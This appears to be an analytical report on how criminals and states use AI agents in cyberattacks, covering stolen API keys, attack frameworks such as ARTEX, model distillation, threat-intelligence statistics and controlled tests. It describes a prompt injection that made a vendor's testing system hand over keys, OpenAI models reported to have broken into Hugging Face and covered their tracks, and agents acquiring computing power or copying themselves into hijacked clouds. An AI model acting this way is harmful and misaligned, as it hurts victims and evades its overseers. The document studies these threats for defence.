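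Some operators of noisy tools also seem to want long-lasting access. One script on the exploit_agent server removed webshells that other attackers had installed. Evicting rivals makes sense for an intruder who means to keep or sell the access, but much less for one who plans to leave within hours. Intruders who want lasting access have the same reason as spies to avoid noise that could expose them.

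The attackers also may not have chosen to trade stealth for speed. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) describes ARTEX and similar systems as frameworks for penetration testing, and testers working with a company's permission often don't need to hide. Criminals who adopted this software got its noise along with its speed, and may not have had a quieter agent available. Google expects the tools to become stealthier as they and the models behind them improve. If that happens through general progress, criminals will get more stealth without paying anyone to develop it.

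### The work criminals keep

In the cases Anthropic describes, people still set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. But setting targets can mean choosing a rule that determines most of the victims. The ShinyHunters affiliates often attacked whichever companies' keys they found, and exploit_agent could attack only sites that ran the software it was monitoring.

A gang has some reason to check the victims its agent picks, because an agent that selects only for weak security could choose one as likely to provoke a government as Colonial Pipeline was. Checking each victim's name would take little time and avoid the worst mistakes.

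Using an agent to negotiate is harder to justify when the ransom is large. Suppose an agent saves $1,000 of a negotiator's time. By the condition g > pC, using it for a $2 million ransom makes sense only if it adds less than a 1 in 2,000 chance of losing the payment. For a $5,000 ransom, the gang could accept any added risk below 20 percent. Agents are therefore likely to take over small negotiations first. The 2025 extortion case shows that a model could already suggest a price and write the demand. A negotiating agent would also have to read the victim's replies, which could contain instructions planted to trick it.

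Anthropic's account of the ShinyHunters affiliates doesn't describe agents negotiating or laundering money. Hughes and colleagues found no market for agents that cash out, at least up to January 2026, and laundering still depends on people willing to move the money. One attacker in the ShinyHunters cases claimed to have partly avoided this problem by reporting security flaws to two companies the attacker had also extorted and collecting legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000, which are very small compared with a large ransom.

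The remaining human work limits how much a gang can earn from faster theft. If each of 40 corporate victims needed ten hours of negotiation and laundering, 34 hours of work by agents would leave one person with ten 40-hour weeks of work. Such a gang would gain more from an agent that could collect the money than from one that could steal data faster or hide better.

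## Covert use of deployed models and stolen computing power

In every one of these intrusions where investigators could identify the language model, it was a general-purpose model built by a company. The attackers rented it under false pretences, used it through somebody else's account, or downloaded it. Groups that only use existing models have little influence on what developers train those models to do. But attackers also pay for scaffolds, and the trade in stolen access helps some AI companies copy stronger models.

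### Ways to get hold of a model

One way to misuse a deployed model is to lie to it. GTG-1002's operators claimed to be testing clients' defences. According to Google, a hacking group told the company's Gemini model to act as a senior security auditor while the group looked for flaws in routers. This method is free, but the developer can still read the requests and close the account.

Another way is to steal an API key. Companies often leave keys by mistake in public code, phone apps and chatbots, and Anthropic says criminals search for them constantly. Brokers sell many of the stolen keys to fraudulent resellers, who send customers' requests through one key after another until each stops working. Google also found attackers using software that opens accounts in bulk and exploits their free trials.

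Attackers need no account to use open-weight models, and they can keep several ready. Unit 42 describes a Chinese-speaking hacker who used DeepSeek to run attacks and had also set up Qwen, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax, so losing access to one model would not have stopped the operation for long.

### What a stolen key is worth

According to Anthropic, someone who steals an AI key can resell it, use computing power at the owner's expense, and disguise their own activity as the owner's.

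The resale market is growing quickly. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that average prices for stolen AI accounts more than doubled during the year. Security researchers call the theft of model access "LLMjacking". *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) describes how some criminals break in and others, known as "LLM Mixers", pool and resell the stolen access. Some victims' bills grew by more than $100,000 in a day, and some reached $1 million before anyone cut the thieves off.

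Few attackers need that much computing power for their own intrusions. At the illustrative price used earlier, planning one of Vapor Panda's intrusions would have cost about $420, so $100,000 would cover the planning for nearly 240. A thief with access to a large company's account therefore has good reason to sell most of the computing power.

Not everyone who buys stolen access to AI models is a hacker. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* found in 2024 that some thieves only wanted free use of a model, while others sold access to people whom AI companies had banned or to customers in countries under sanctions. The size of the market is therefore a poor measure of demand for covert agents, but criminals have organised themselves to supply AI. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes a campaign in which three linked groups found, checked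 and sold access to exposed AI systems. Decoy systems recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026.

An attacker may value stolen accounts more for the cover they provide than for the money they save. A campaign that uses $1,000 of AI a day would double the bill of a company that normally spends that much. If the attacker spreads the use over 20 such companies, each bill rises by 5 percent, which might look like a busy week. But the model's developer can still see the requests and notice that somebody is asking for help with a break-in.

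### A month on other people's keys

GTG-50029, the French-speaking activist who attacked European political organisations, ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys. The activist wrote a program that searched public software packages for exposed keys, tested them, and rotated requests among those that worked. This mixed the activist's traffic with the key owners' traffic.

Anthropic found that the activist broke into at least 14 of the 42 targets it tracked, or at least a third. GTG-1002 broke into a handful of its 30, but political parties and small media outlets are probably easier to break into than large technology companies. The activist took an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of databases, including information on party donors and members. One person also used tens of millions of records from these and earlier thefts to build a search engine that let people look up supporters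 of the targeted political movement by name.

Criminal gangs can pay for AI out of their profits, and states out of their budgets. An activist who publishes stolen data for political reasons earns nothing from it, so free computing power makes a bigger difference to them. In this case, someone with no obvious source of money ran a campaign using stolen keys.

Other criminals, including some ShinyHunters affiliates, came across AI keys while robbing companies and switched to using them for their own attacks. One affiliate used a single key for about three weeks, including to break into a French retail chain. This suggests that the key's owner either wasn't checking the bill or didn't see anything unusual in it.

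### Attacks on AI companies and their customers

GTG-50020, the Russian-speaking criminal with two systems of agents, robbed hotel booking and financial technology platforms before turning to AI companies. The criminal planted instructions that led an AI vendor's automated testing system to hand over the vendor's keys for several AI providers. The criminal's operation automatically switched to those keys and continued attacking the vendor and unrelated targets at the vendor's expense.

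The same criminal then attacked about 30 AI companies in four days by adapting a method that had already worked. The stated goal was access to a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't released. The criminal tried more than a dozen routes to the model, and all of them failed.

This is good evidence that at least one criminal wanted a stronger model than anyone was selling. But the criminal tried to steal it from a developer rather than build one. Even a successful theft would have given Anthropic a reason to improve its security, not to train Claude to be better at hacking. A stolen key would also have worked only temporarily, because Anthropic could have cancelled the key.

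GTG-50021, a group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers, advertised discounted access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole customers' Anthropic logins, which the group sold to other resellers.

Fraud of this kind should discourage investment in better criminal AI, because buyers won't pay much for quality they can't check. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* describes another case, in which Xantharox, advertised on the dark web as a purpose-built hacking AI, turned out to be free tools connected to public models such as Gemini.

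### AI running in a victim's cloud

Some intruders take computing power as well as access keys. In April 2026, one used a leaked access token to enter a company's cloud account. According to Mitchell, the intruder switched on AI services, started servers and asked for higher limits on graphics processors, the chips that run most large AI models. Channel Insider's *Google Warns AI Agent Attacks Put MSPs, Cloud Customers at Risk* adds that the intruder also installed agent frameworks. That suggests the intruder wanted the extra processors to run agents, though training a model would require the same kind of hardware.

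A spy can avoid a model developer's monitoring by running a model on a victim's computers. Google suspects that UNC6508, an espionage group with links to China, installed an open-weight model on cloud systems it had already broken into, where no AI company would have seen its requests (Ticong, 2026, *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks*). UNC6508 had previously stayed in some research networks for more than a year, so it had a lot to lose from being noticed.

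This is the closest known case to the self-contained agent that should be useful for espionage. But a cloud system has far more computing power than an ordinary office machine, and the published accounts don't establish that the model ran the intrusion or could have continued without its operators. The group also took on a new risk in place of the old one, because the victim might notice the extra computing. Ticong points out, though, that research institutions use so much computing that staff could easily miss an unauthorised model.

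### Whether the agent or its operator acquires the resources

These cases involve acquiring money and computing power, which is one of the takeover-relevant abilities. Whether they are evidence that AI has this ability depends on who decided to acquire the resources. If a person steals a key and gives it to an agent, the theft shows only that people can acquire computing power.

GTG-50029 is mostly a case of that kind. The activist wanted the keys, built the software to collect them and used AI in the rest of the campaign. GTG-50020's operation went further by switching to a victim's keys automatically, but a simple rule in the scaffold could do this, and Anthropic doesn't say that a model came up with the idea. In the April case, Google attributes the requests for more processors to the intruder but doesn't show whether a person or an agent sent them.

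An AI with its own aims could nevertheless use the same skill. If an agent spends $50 on computing to find a key good for $500 of computing, it can use that $500 to look for more keys. It can repeat this without human help as long as exposed keys remain plentiful and owners are slow to cancel them. GTG-50029 used stolen keys for a month in the spring of 2026, which suggests that both conditions held then.

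An API key gives an agent much less independence than a copy of its own weights would, because the model still runs on its developer's computers and the developer can refuse further requests. An open-weight model in a hijacked cloud is more worrying, because an agent that installed itself there would have both copied itself and acquired computing power. In UNC6508's case, though, the operators installed the model, according to the available accounts.

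Agents have shown more initiative in choosing victims, though people still usually choose the targets. UT Austin's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* describes a hacker from a Unit 42 report who sent an agent one instruction over Telegram and left it to work. The agent compared software flaws by severity and by how many people used each product, then chose a new target by itself. But Unit 42 attributes the confirmed successes to the hacker's own manual work. The agent also exposed the whole operation by accidentally publishing the contents of its working directory, so it wasn't yet very good at hiding. It looked for more victims because its operator wanted them, and there is no sign that it looked for computing power of its own.

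### Public attack frameworks

GTG-1002 had to build its own scaffold, but by 2026 an attacker could download PentAGI, a free framework that does much of the same work. GTG-50020 and GTG-50029 used public frameworks like it.

Google found a suspected China-linked group using the tools Hexstrike and Strix against a Japanese technology company and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. Hexstrike let an agent choose among existing scanning tools, and a separate memory system kept track of what it had found. Strix used several agents to look for flaws and check whether they were real. The group had therefore used publicly available software to assemble a fairly complete system for the early stages of an intrusion.

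CyberStrikeAI divides the work still further. According to The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026), someone used it in October 2026 to run 44 agents against organisations mostly in Japan. The security company TrendAI found the operation on an exposed server. The platform can handle everything from reconnaissance to data theft. It had produced reports in the same format on at least 19 organisations, 16 of them Japanese.

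Those reports covered attempts to confirm weaknesses, so they don't show that the attacker stole from 19 organisations. TrendAI couldn't tell which AI models the attacks used, and it found nothing especially new in the methods. It compared the work to "looking for unlocked doors", with AI making it possible to try thousands at once. TrendAI also studied a separate operation in which a person led the attacks with some help from AI, partly to obtain a large amount of cheap AI capacity.

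ARTEX, the framework that Vapor Panda used, has spread further than any other framework with public counts. YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026) dates ARTEX's release to 26 July and its withdrawal to 8 October. Attackers were using ARTEX within weeks of its release. Its documentation cites Cairn, another Chinese tool, as a model for its design.

The FBI issued an alert about ARTEX on 13 November. Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), which reproduces the text, describes thefts from South Korean financial institutions that exposed the data of about 67,000 people, and a break-in at ConnectWise's backup service that led to attempted logins at more than 2,250 customers. Some intruders gained privileged access in under three hours. Most of the details in the alert come from security companies, so it doesn't independently confirm their reports.

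ARTEX works with any large language model (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*). Criminals can therefore switch models, much as Cyber Command plans to, and benefit from each new release.

Withdrawing the code didn't stop its spread. In early November researchers could see more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels on the public internet. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a cumulative count of 8,427 panels by 24 November, 90 percent of which researchers first saw after the developer withdrew the code. Some panels belong to researchers and legitimate testers, so neither number is a count of attackers. Both counts would also miss any attacker who was careful enough to keep the panel off the public internet.

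Criminals also face risks from free software. One copy of ARTEX, downloaded about 9,000 times, contained a backdoor that let outsiders take over the user's computer. At least 62 installations of that copy were running in early November.

On 5 December the FBI widened its warning to cover AI attack frameworks in general. *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the bureau wants organisations to isolate compromised systems automatically and let staff review the decision afterwards. If many organisations do this, thieves will have more reason to pay for tools that avoid detection.

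### The case that covert buyers only borrow

These cases fit the view that attackers mostly use models ordinary customers have already paid for. GTG-50029 used Claude, the hacker in Unit 42's report used DeepSeek, and Xantharox used public models while claiming to be special. None of them needed a developer to train a model for covert work.

Legitimate demand from security testers also helps to pay for the scaffolds. Lin, Jones and colleagues built a scaffold called ARTEMIS and tested it on a university network of about 8,000 computers (*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, 2025). ARTEMIS is unrelated to ARTEX, but it has a similar purpose and also uses several agents. Security research would probably have produced tools like ARTEX even without criminal customers.

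PROMPTSPY, spyware for Android phones, sends a description of the screen to a small, cheap Gemini model and uses the reply to decide where to tap, which Google says helps the spyware keep itself running. Conventional code handles its other functions, including blocking attempts to uninstall it. The makers of PROMPTSPY wanted a covert program, but they only needed the model to understand a phone's screen, an ordinary ability that is also useful for helping people with their phones.

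General training can also produce dangerous behaviour without a covert buyer. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the AI company Hugging Face and covered their tracks. Mancini (2026), in *Google*, describes this as the first case of rogue OpenAI models acting outside human instructions. OpenAI sells its models mainly to ordinary users and businesses, so the breach weakens the claim that abilities such as stealth will arrive late unless spies or criminals pay for them.

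### The case that they also create abilities

Covert users modify the tools they borrow. GTG-50029 added a system for rotating stolen keys, and GTG-20006 added agents that rebuilt malware. YAC News reports that researchers at ReversingLabs examined 184 copies of ARTEX and sorted them into 11 families, some of which used other names or hid behind innocent-looking web pages. Legitimate testers have little use for most of this concealment. These changes make the operation or its software harder to recognise, but they don't make the model itself better at hiding.

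Somebody is also selling a version of ARTEX called ARTEX PRO, which suggests there is a market for attack scaffolds, or at least a seller who expects one. This doesn't show who the customers are or how much they pay, and some could be legitimate testers.

A framework that attacks thousands of systems could also generate training data, because it records which actions an agent took and whether they worked. Paid practice environments produce similar records, but attackers would not have to pay to use their victims' systems. A group could use these records to tune an open-weight model, although failed attacks would alert some victims. Nobody has published evidence of attackers doing this, but the records already exist on many servers.

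The trade in stolen access has a larger indirect effect, because it helps companies copy stronger models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Distillation is common, but Google forbids distilling its models without permission and regards doing so as theft. Anthropic says companies based in China have copied Claude by sending requests through services that use false identities, stolen cards and stolen API keys. So some of the keys that criminals steal probably help to train other models.

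Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone. At the peak, more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts generated nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or about 850 each. Anthropic competes with these companies, so it has an interest in presenting their methods as illegitimate. But Mitchell reports that Google describes campaigns against its own models that each used more than 100 million prompts.

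Copying general reasoning can also transfer dangerous skills. In Anthropic's research, distilled models improved at hacking even when the copied exchanges contained little about it, and the original model's safeguards didn't transfer. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek copied Claude's reasoning during July. Hackers have used DeepSeek's models in several of the cases above, but these reports don't show how much of the models' hacking ability came from Claude. Distillation mainly spreads abilities the stronger model already had, so it could bring dangerous abilities to unmonitored models sooner without changing when the first model acquires them.

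Zhipu, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, tried to copy hacking skill. Anthropic says Zhipu's researchers turned public records of software flaws into hacking challenges and collected another American company's answers to them. They used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade those answers. They had first tried Anthropic's stronger Fable model, but stopped because its safeguards made the results worse.

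Zhipu is a commercial developer, and its customers may want a model that can find flaws in their own software. Its campaign is good evidence that a company will train models for hacking skill, but not that a spy agency or gang paid for the training. If Zhipu releases the resulting model for anyone to download, as it has done with earlier GLM models, attackers will get the skill anyway.

### Evidence of models trained for covert work

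Attackers can make a model better at hacking without changing its weights. Google found some attackers experimenting with a Claude Code add-on that contains lessons from more than 85,000 real security flaws, which a Chinese website had collected between 2010 and 2016. The model uses this material as a guide while it works, so the improvement is immediate but disappears when the add-on is removed.

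Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* reports that UNC6508 has specifically targeted AI research at North American universities and at medical and military institutions. A government could use stolen research to build its own models, for hacking or other purposes. Criminals have also stolen private models, but in the healthcare case Google described, they used the model to demand a ransom.

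The table sets out the evidence that bears most directly on whether covert actors have trained or tuned a model.

| Evidence | Who was responsible | Sign of training for covert work |
|---|---|---|
| Add-on with 85,000 past flaws | Attackers whom Google observed | None, since the weights stayed the same |
| Xantharox | Criminal sellers | None, despite the advertising |
| Open-weight model in victims' clouds | UNC6508, suspected | None reported |
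| Theft of AI research | UNC6508 | Possible, but the purpose is unknown |
| Copying of hacking skill | Zhipu | Strong evidence of training for hacking, but by a commercial developer |
| "Model training" in a budget request | US Cyber Command | Possible, but the request doesn't say what the models would do |

None of this is a confirmed case of a spy agency or criminal group training a model for covert work. The lack of confirmed cases is fairly good evidence that criminals aren't training such models, because investigators have recovered files from many careless criminals and keep finding the same public models. It is much weaker evidence about states, which could keep such a model on private computers. Even during an intrusion, a tuned model might look just like the public version, and TrendAI couldn't identify the models used in the Japanese attacks.

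The better-funded groups could probably afford to retrain a model. By the earlier estimate, the computing for a thousand training tasks would cost about $2.4 million. Three victims with bills of $1 million each would together have lost more than that, but a thief would need control of graphics processors, because a key to somebody else's model usually isn't enough to retrain it. Practice tasks and skilled staff would be harder to get than the computing power. For most attackers, retraining would be worth the trouble only if the tuned model were much better than the next public release.

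## What counts across many attackers and incidents show

Investigators tend to write up attacks that are unusually large, new or badly hidden. These cases can show that somebody wanted a covert agent, but not what most attackers use AI for. Anthropic's study of 832 accounts it banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026 gives a broader view. Government agencies and security companies also publish counts of flaws and breaches.

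### How Anthropic classified the accounts

Automated safeguards and Anthropic's investigators picked out the accounts. Guru and colleagues kept those with enough detail about the owner's activity, summarized each one, and matched the activities to techniques in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. For example, if someone had Claude write a disguised program and then search a hacked computer for engine designs, the account would get separate entries for writing malware, disguising it and collecting data. The 832 accounts produced 13,873 entries, or about 17 each, covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics.

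Each entry records that somebody used Claude for a technique, whether or not the technique worked. The study is therefore fairly good evidence of demand, but it doesn't reliably measure damage.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds up how threatening the user seems, how much the model contributed to the harm the user asked for, and how much harm resulted or could have. Traditional formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any of them makes the total zero. As an illustration, a novice with no bad intentions who accidentally gets Claude to build a self-spreading exploit might get 0, 9 and 9 out of 10 for the three parts. Multiplying these gives 0, while adding them gives 18 out of 30, or 60 on a 100-point scale. Anthropic wanted its staff to notice such cases, along with criminals who have working malware but no known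 victim. But a high score doesn't mean an attack was likely to succeed.

### What people used Claude for

Most of the users wanted help preparing an attack. Far fewer used Claude to move around inside a victim's network.

| Use of Claude | Accounts | Share of the 832 |
|---|---|---|
| Evading defences by any method | About 702 | 84.4% |
| Writing malware | 560 | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | About 538 | 64.7% |
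| Collecting data from a compromised computer | About 465 | 55.9% |
| Weakening or disabling defences | About 457 | 54.9% |
| Lateral movement | 54 | 6.5% |

Much of the high demand for stealth in the first row is for a modest kind, in which the AI hides a program rather than itself, as with GTG-20006's rebuilt malware. At least 430 accounts must have used Claude both to evade defences and to write malware, since the counts for the two uses, 702 and 560, add up to 430 more than the total of 832 accounts. People who write malware usually want it to get past security products, and they can ask for that help before the attack starts. The highest-risk and lowest-risk users sought evasion about equally often, so it seems to be a routine part of the work rather than a sign of spying.

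Some users had Claude help them manage accounts automatically and keep websites from recognising their browsers. This fits the demand that Hughes, Collier and Thomas found among people who run networks of fake accounts.

Fifty-four accounts (6.5 percent) used Claude for lateral movement. That share probably understates how many of these attackers would have wanted the help, because many may never have got into a network, and Anthropic may have closed some accounts before their owners reached that stage. But other attackers may have preferred to do the work by hand or with conventional tools, which would mean little demand for an agent that does it.

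### Why skill and variety predicted so little

The 54 accounts had an average risk score of 56.4, against 46.8 for the whole sample, and no other technique predicted the score nearly as well. This is partly because the score counts how much help someone gets from a model and how close they are to causing harm, and both are greater when someone uses the model inside a live network.

Neither technical skill nor the number of techniques predicted the risk score well. Guru and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.28 between skill and the score, after removing skill from the score to avoid comparing it with itself. The correlation between the number of techniques and the score was 0.27. Squaring these figures shows that each factor accounts for only 7 or 8 percent of the variation in risk. People who used only the chat interface scored about the same as those who used Claude Code.

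One explanation is that AI lets unskilled people use techniques they couldn't manage alone, so a long list of techniques no longer shows much about the attacker. The typical account used 16 techniques, which Guru and colleagues say might have suggested a well-resourced group five years ago. The law firm Mishcon's briefing *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) treats the results as evidence that AI raises weak attackers to the level of much stronger ones. That is plausible, but the study includes no attackers working without AI, so it can't measure how much AI helped.

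GTG-1002, the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign, received the maximum score of 100. It used 30 techniques. Dozens of medium-risk users used about as many, and several low-risk users used more. Anthropic concludes that the group stood out because of its scaffold, but the score also counts the user's threat profile and the harm done. A suspected state group that broke into government agencies would score high on both even with a much cruder scaffold. The evidence does show that nobody could have picked out GTG-1002 from its list of techniques.

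ATT&CK has no label for an agent that carries an attack from one stage to the next by itself, so the study can't show how many other users had built something similar. This is the study's biggest gap as evidence about autonomy.

### The growth in riskier accounts

The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33 percent in the first six months to 56 percent in the second. Anthropic accepts that better detection may have contributed.

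Detection would have had to improve a great deal to explain the whole change. The ratio of riskier to low-risk accounts rose from about 0.5 in the first period to nearly 1.3 in the second. If the attackers themselves hadn't changed, Anthropic must have become about 2.5 times as likely to catch and document a riskier attacker, relative to a low-risk one. That would be impossible if it had already been catching more than 40 percent of the riskier attackers, unless it also got worse at catching low-risk ones. But nobody outside Anthropic knows what share it caught, and it may have been far below 40 percent.

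The typical number of techniques per account was 16 in both periods. If investigators had just been recording more about each account, that number should have risen. The mix of techniques did change, with searches for user accounts inside a victim's systems rising by 8.9 percent and automated data theft by 6.2 percent, while building attack tools fell by 12 percent and phishing by 8.6 percent.

These shifts are small compared with the jump in risk ratings. Perhaps many accounts in the first period scored just below medium, and a slight increase in scores moved many of them up to that rating. Behaviour could then have changed much less than the rise from 33 to 56 percent suggests.

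Claude also improved during the year, and attackers may have asked it to do more inside networks because it had become able to. In that case they were taking advantage of general progress in AI, not funding it. Guru and colleagues say the number of attackers using AI is also growing, but they report only shares of a selected sample, and those can't establish that the total grew.

### Exploited software flaws

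Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) counts the flaws that attackers used, with or without AI. Mascellino's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports that the number rose from an average of 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18 a month between January and August 2026. Zero-days rose from eight a month to 11. N-days, the rest, rose from about 2.5 a month to seven and made up about 60 percent of the increase.

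Google did not measure AI's part in this. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, quotes Google's researchers as saying "it is possible" that attackers find it easier to use AI to turn patches and public announcements into working attacks. This explanation is reasonable because the exploit_agent system has turned patches and announcements into working attacks, but the monthly totals don't separate attacks that used AI from those that didn't.

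Attackers exploited 22 zero-days in August 2026. If the 2026 monthly average of 11 includes August, the other seven months averaged about nine, barely more than in 2025. Otto describes 11 as the average before August, which would mean the rise began earlier. Either way, one month can't establish a trend, especially since a single attack can use several flaws. In *Look What You Made Us Patch* (2026), Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues say that chains of three or more flaws inflated the 2025 count for mobile phones.

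Charrier and colleagues counted 90 zero-days in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. The number of known zero-days stayed within its usual range even though hundreds of attackers were using Claude in 2025 and GTG-1002 ran its campaign that year. This fits the case reports, in which agents mostly relied on known weaknesses.

AI can also lead to more attacks even when no attacker uses it. Vendors and researchers disclosed 5,045 flaws in January 2026 and 10,740 in August, and many of them now use AI to look for flaws. Each disclosure gives attackers a possible N-day. Attackers used only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026, but they can exploit useful ones quickly. An AI research agent called Hacktron found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group was exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups were doing so within a week.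 There is good evidence that AI found the flaw, but not that the attackers used AI to exploit it.

Exploitation increased most for the most dangerous flaws. In all of 2025, attackers exploited 28 flaws that Google rated high-risk. In the first eight months of 2026, they exploited 75, about four times as many per month.

Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches is consistent with this. According to Mishcon, intruders exploited a flaw to get in in 31 percent of breaches, up from 20 percent a year earlier, overtaking stolen credentials as the most common way in. A drop in other kinds of breach could also raise this share, but they would have had to fall by about 44 percent to explain the whole increase.

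The 31 percent figure doesn't measure AI use. Anthropic also supplied Verizon with 11 months of the data it used for its own study, so the two reports aren't independent evidence where they agree about attackers' use of AI.

### Warnings from national agencies

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, reported on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It attributed them to software it calls "agentic offensive frameworks". It said ARTEX was attracting the most attention, and also named Cairn, PentAGI, RedAmon, Xalgorix and Darkmoon. The evidence that AI was involved comes from incidents that organisations reported. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) gives no number for the rise, so outsiders can't check its size.

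Martin (2026) noted in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that in late September, when vendors were already issuing patches at record rates, nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of an "unprecedented rise" to come. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts still hadn't seen exploitation increase in line with the number of flaws. Three weeks later the NCSC dated the rise to September, which is a little puzzling given these earlier reports.

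Victims may have taken weeks to discover and report the attacks. Or attackers may have switched to AI for attacks they would have made anyway, in which case AI-assisted attacks would rise by more than total attacks. A rise in September also fits the release of ARTEX in late July. If a free tool caused much of the rise, the figures are much better evidence of how quickly attackers adopt a nearly free tool than of what they would pay for.

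The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (5 December 2026) describes AI-enabled campaigns against several critical infrastructure sectors since at least October. (The Trump administration has ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) The FBI recognises agents partly by their behaviour, such as making decisions fast, quickly changing requests that failed, and using newly found passwords. It also looks for traces of particular tools and draws on victims' reports and its own investigations.

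The FBI has evidence of AI use in particular attacks, but it hasn't published a count. It also named no victims or culprits, according to Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. The civilian cyber agency CISA said only that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. Skinner also describes widespread technology outages in the preceding weeks. Officials attributed most of them to technical faults, so counting them all as AI attacks would have badly overestimated the problem.

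Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, told ITPro that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity". He may be right, but this is an assumption, and "using AI" could mean anything from correcting a phishing email's grammar to running a whole intrusion. If every attacker uses AI for something, we can learn almost nothing about demand for autonomous agents from a count of AI-assisted attacks.

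### Attackers missing from the counts

Anthropic can count only the Claude users it catches, and Mishcon points out that the most capable attackers may avoid Claude because they could be caught. Including only cases with enough detail to classify probably skews the sample in the other direction, towards busier users, because someone who asked for one piece of malware and left would provide little detail.

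Google's counts have similar gaps. Charrier and colleagues include only detected and disclosed zero-days, and they suspect that attackers have become better at concealing their use of browser flaws. They also expect to revise the totals as past incidents come to light, so the figures for the most recent months may be too low. Better detection would raise the counts even if attackers had not become more active.

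A secret state system could be missing from all of these counts. If it did appear, it would count as one user or a few flaws, however much the government had spent on it. One intelligence service that pays to train a stealthy agent could affect the order in which AI abilities arrive more than all 702 accounts that sought help with evasion.

The 2025 zero-days show who is willing to invest in secret access. For the first time, Google attributed more of them to commercial surveillance vendors, such as spyware firms, than to traditional state espionage groups. It attributed at least 10 to groups linked to China, double the 2024 figure, and nine to groups that were probably or certainly after money. These vendors and groups could presumably pay for AI agents too, but the count doesn't show whether they have.

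### Stealth, persistence and autonomy

The NCSC says that attacks with agentic frameworks are noisy and easy to detect, though it warns that this could change if future frameworks prioritise stealth. This assessment is good evidence about public tools such as ARTEX, which defenders can download and study, but weaker evidence about AI agents in general, because quiet ones are harder to find. For example, if half of all AI intrusions were quiet, and investigators recognised 80 percent of the noisy ones but only 5 percent of the quiet ones, 94 percent of the known cases would be noisy.

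Attackers can also stay hidden by choosing machines that are hard to monitor. China-linked groups concentrate on routers, firewalls and similar devices at the edge of a network, most of which can't run the software that defenders use to spot intruders. Charrier and colleagues say this lets the groups keep long-term access. An attacker on an unmonitored machine has less need for an agent that is good at hiding.

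Criminals sometimes want lasting access too. In late September 2025, someone claiming to belong to the CL0P extortion gang emailed executives at many companies, saying their data had been stolen from Oracle business software. The intruders had been exploiting a zero-day in the software since at least 9 August. Each theft may have been quick, but if one victim had noticed, Oracle could have learned of the flaw and fixed it for everyone. A thief with a zero-day that works on many companies therefore has more reason to pay for stealth than one who attacks a single company and leaves.

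Among Anthropic's banned users, those with the highest risk scores were three to five times as likely as the rest to use Claude for webshells. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some of the recent attacks in Britain gave intruders a foothold for later work by agents or people. So there is some demand for persistent access, but a webshell is ordinary software and can maintain that access without an AI agent remaining on the system.

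None of the counts measures autonomy. Even the 54 people who used Claude for lateral movement may have approved every step, and ThreatRoundup reports that in the attacks behind the FBI's warning, people still pick the targets and supervise the tools. To measure autonomy, investigators would have to record how many actions an agent took between human decisions and how risky those actions were. Anthropic's two timed examples from the GTG-1002 campaign come close to such a record, but they are too few to show what is typical.

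## What controlled tests show about the same abilities

In a controlled test, researchers can record every action an agent takes, which investigators of real attacks can seldom do. They can also test general-purpose models that weren't trained for spies or criminals. By 2026 such models could take over undefended networks and install copies of a model on easy targets. The evidence that they can stay hidden is much weaker, partly because most tests don't measure whether they can.

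### Attacks on undefended networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview, the restricted model to which the National Security Agency had access, became the first model to take over the whole network. It failed on a second network, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the office part rather than in those systems. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed both networks, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May.

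| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | No completions, 16 of 32 steps on average | No completions |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 attempts, 22 steps on average | No completions |
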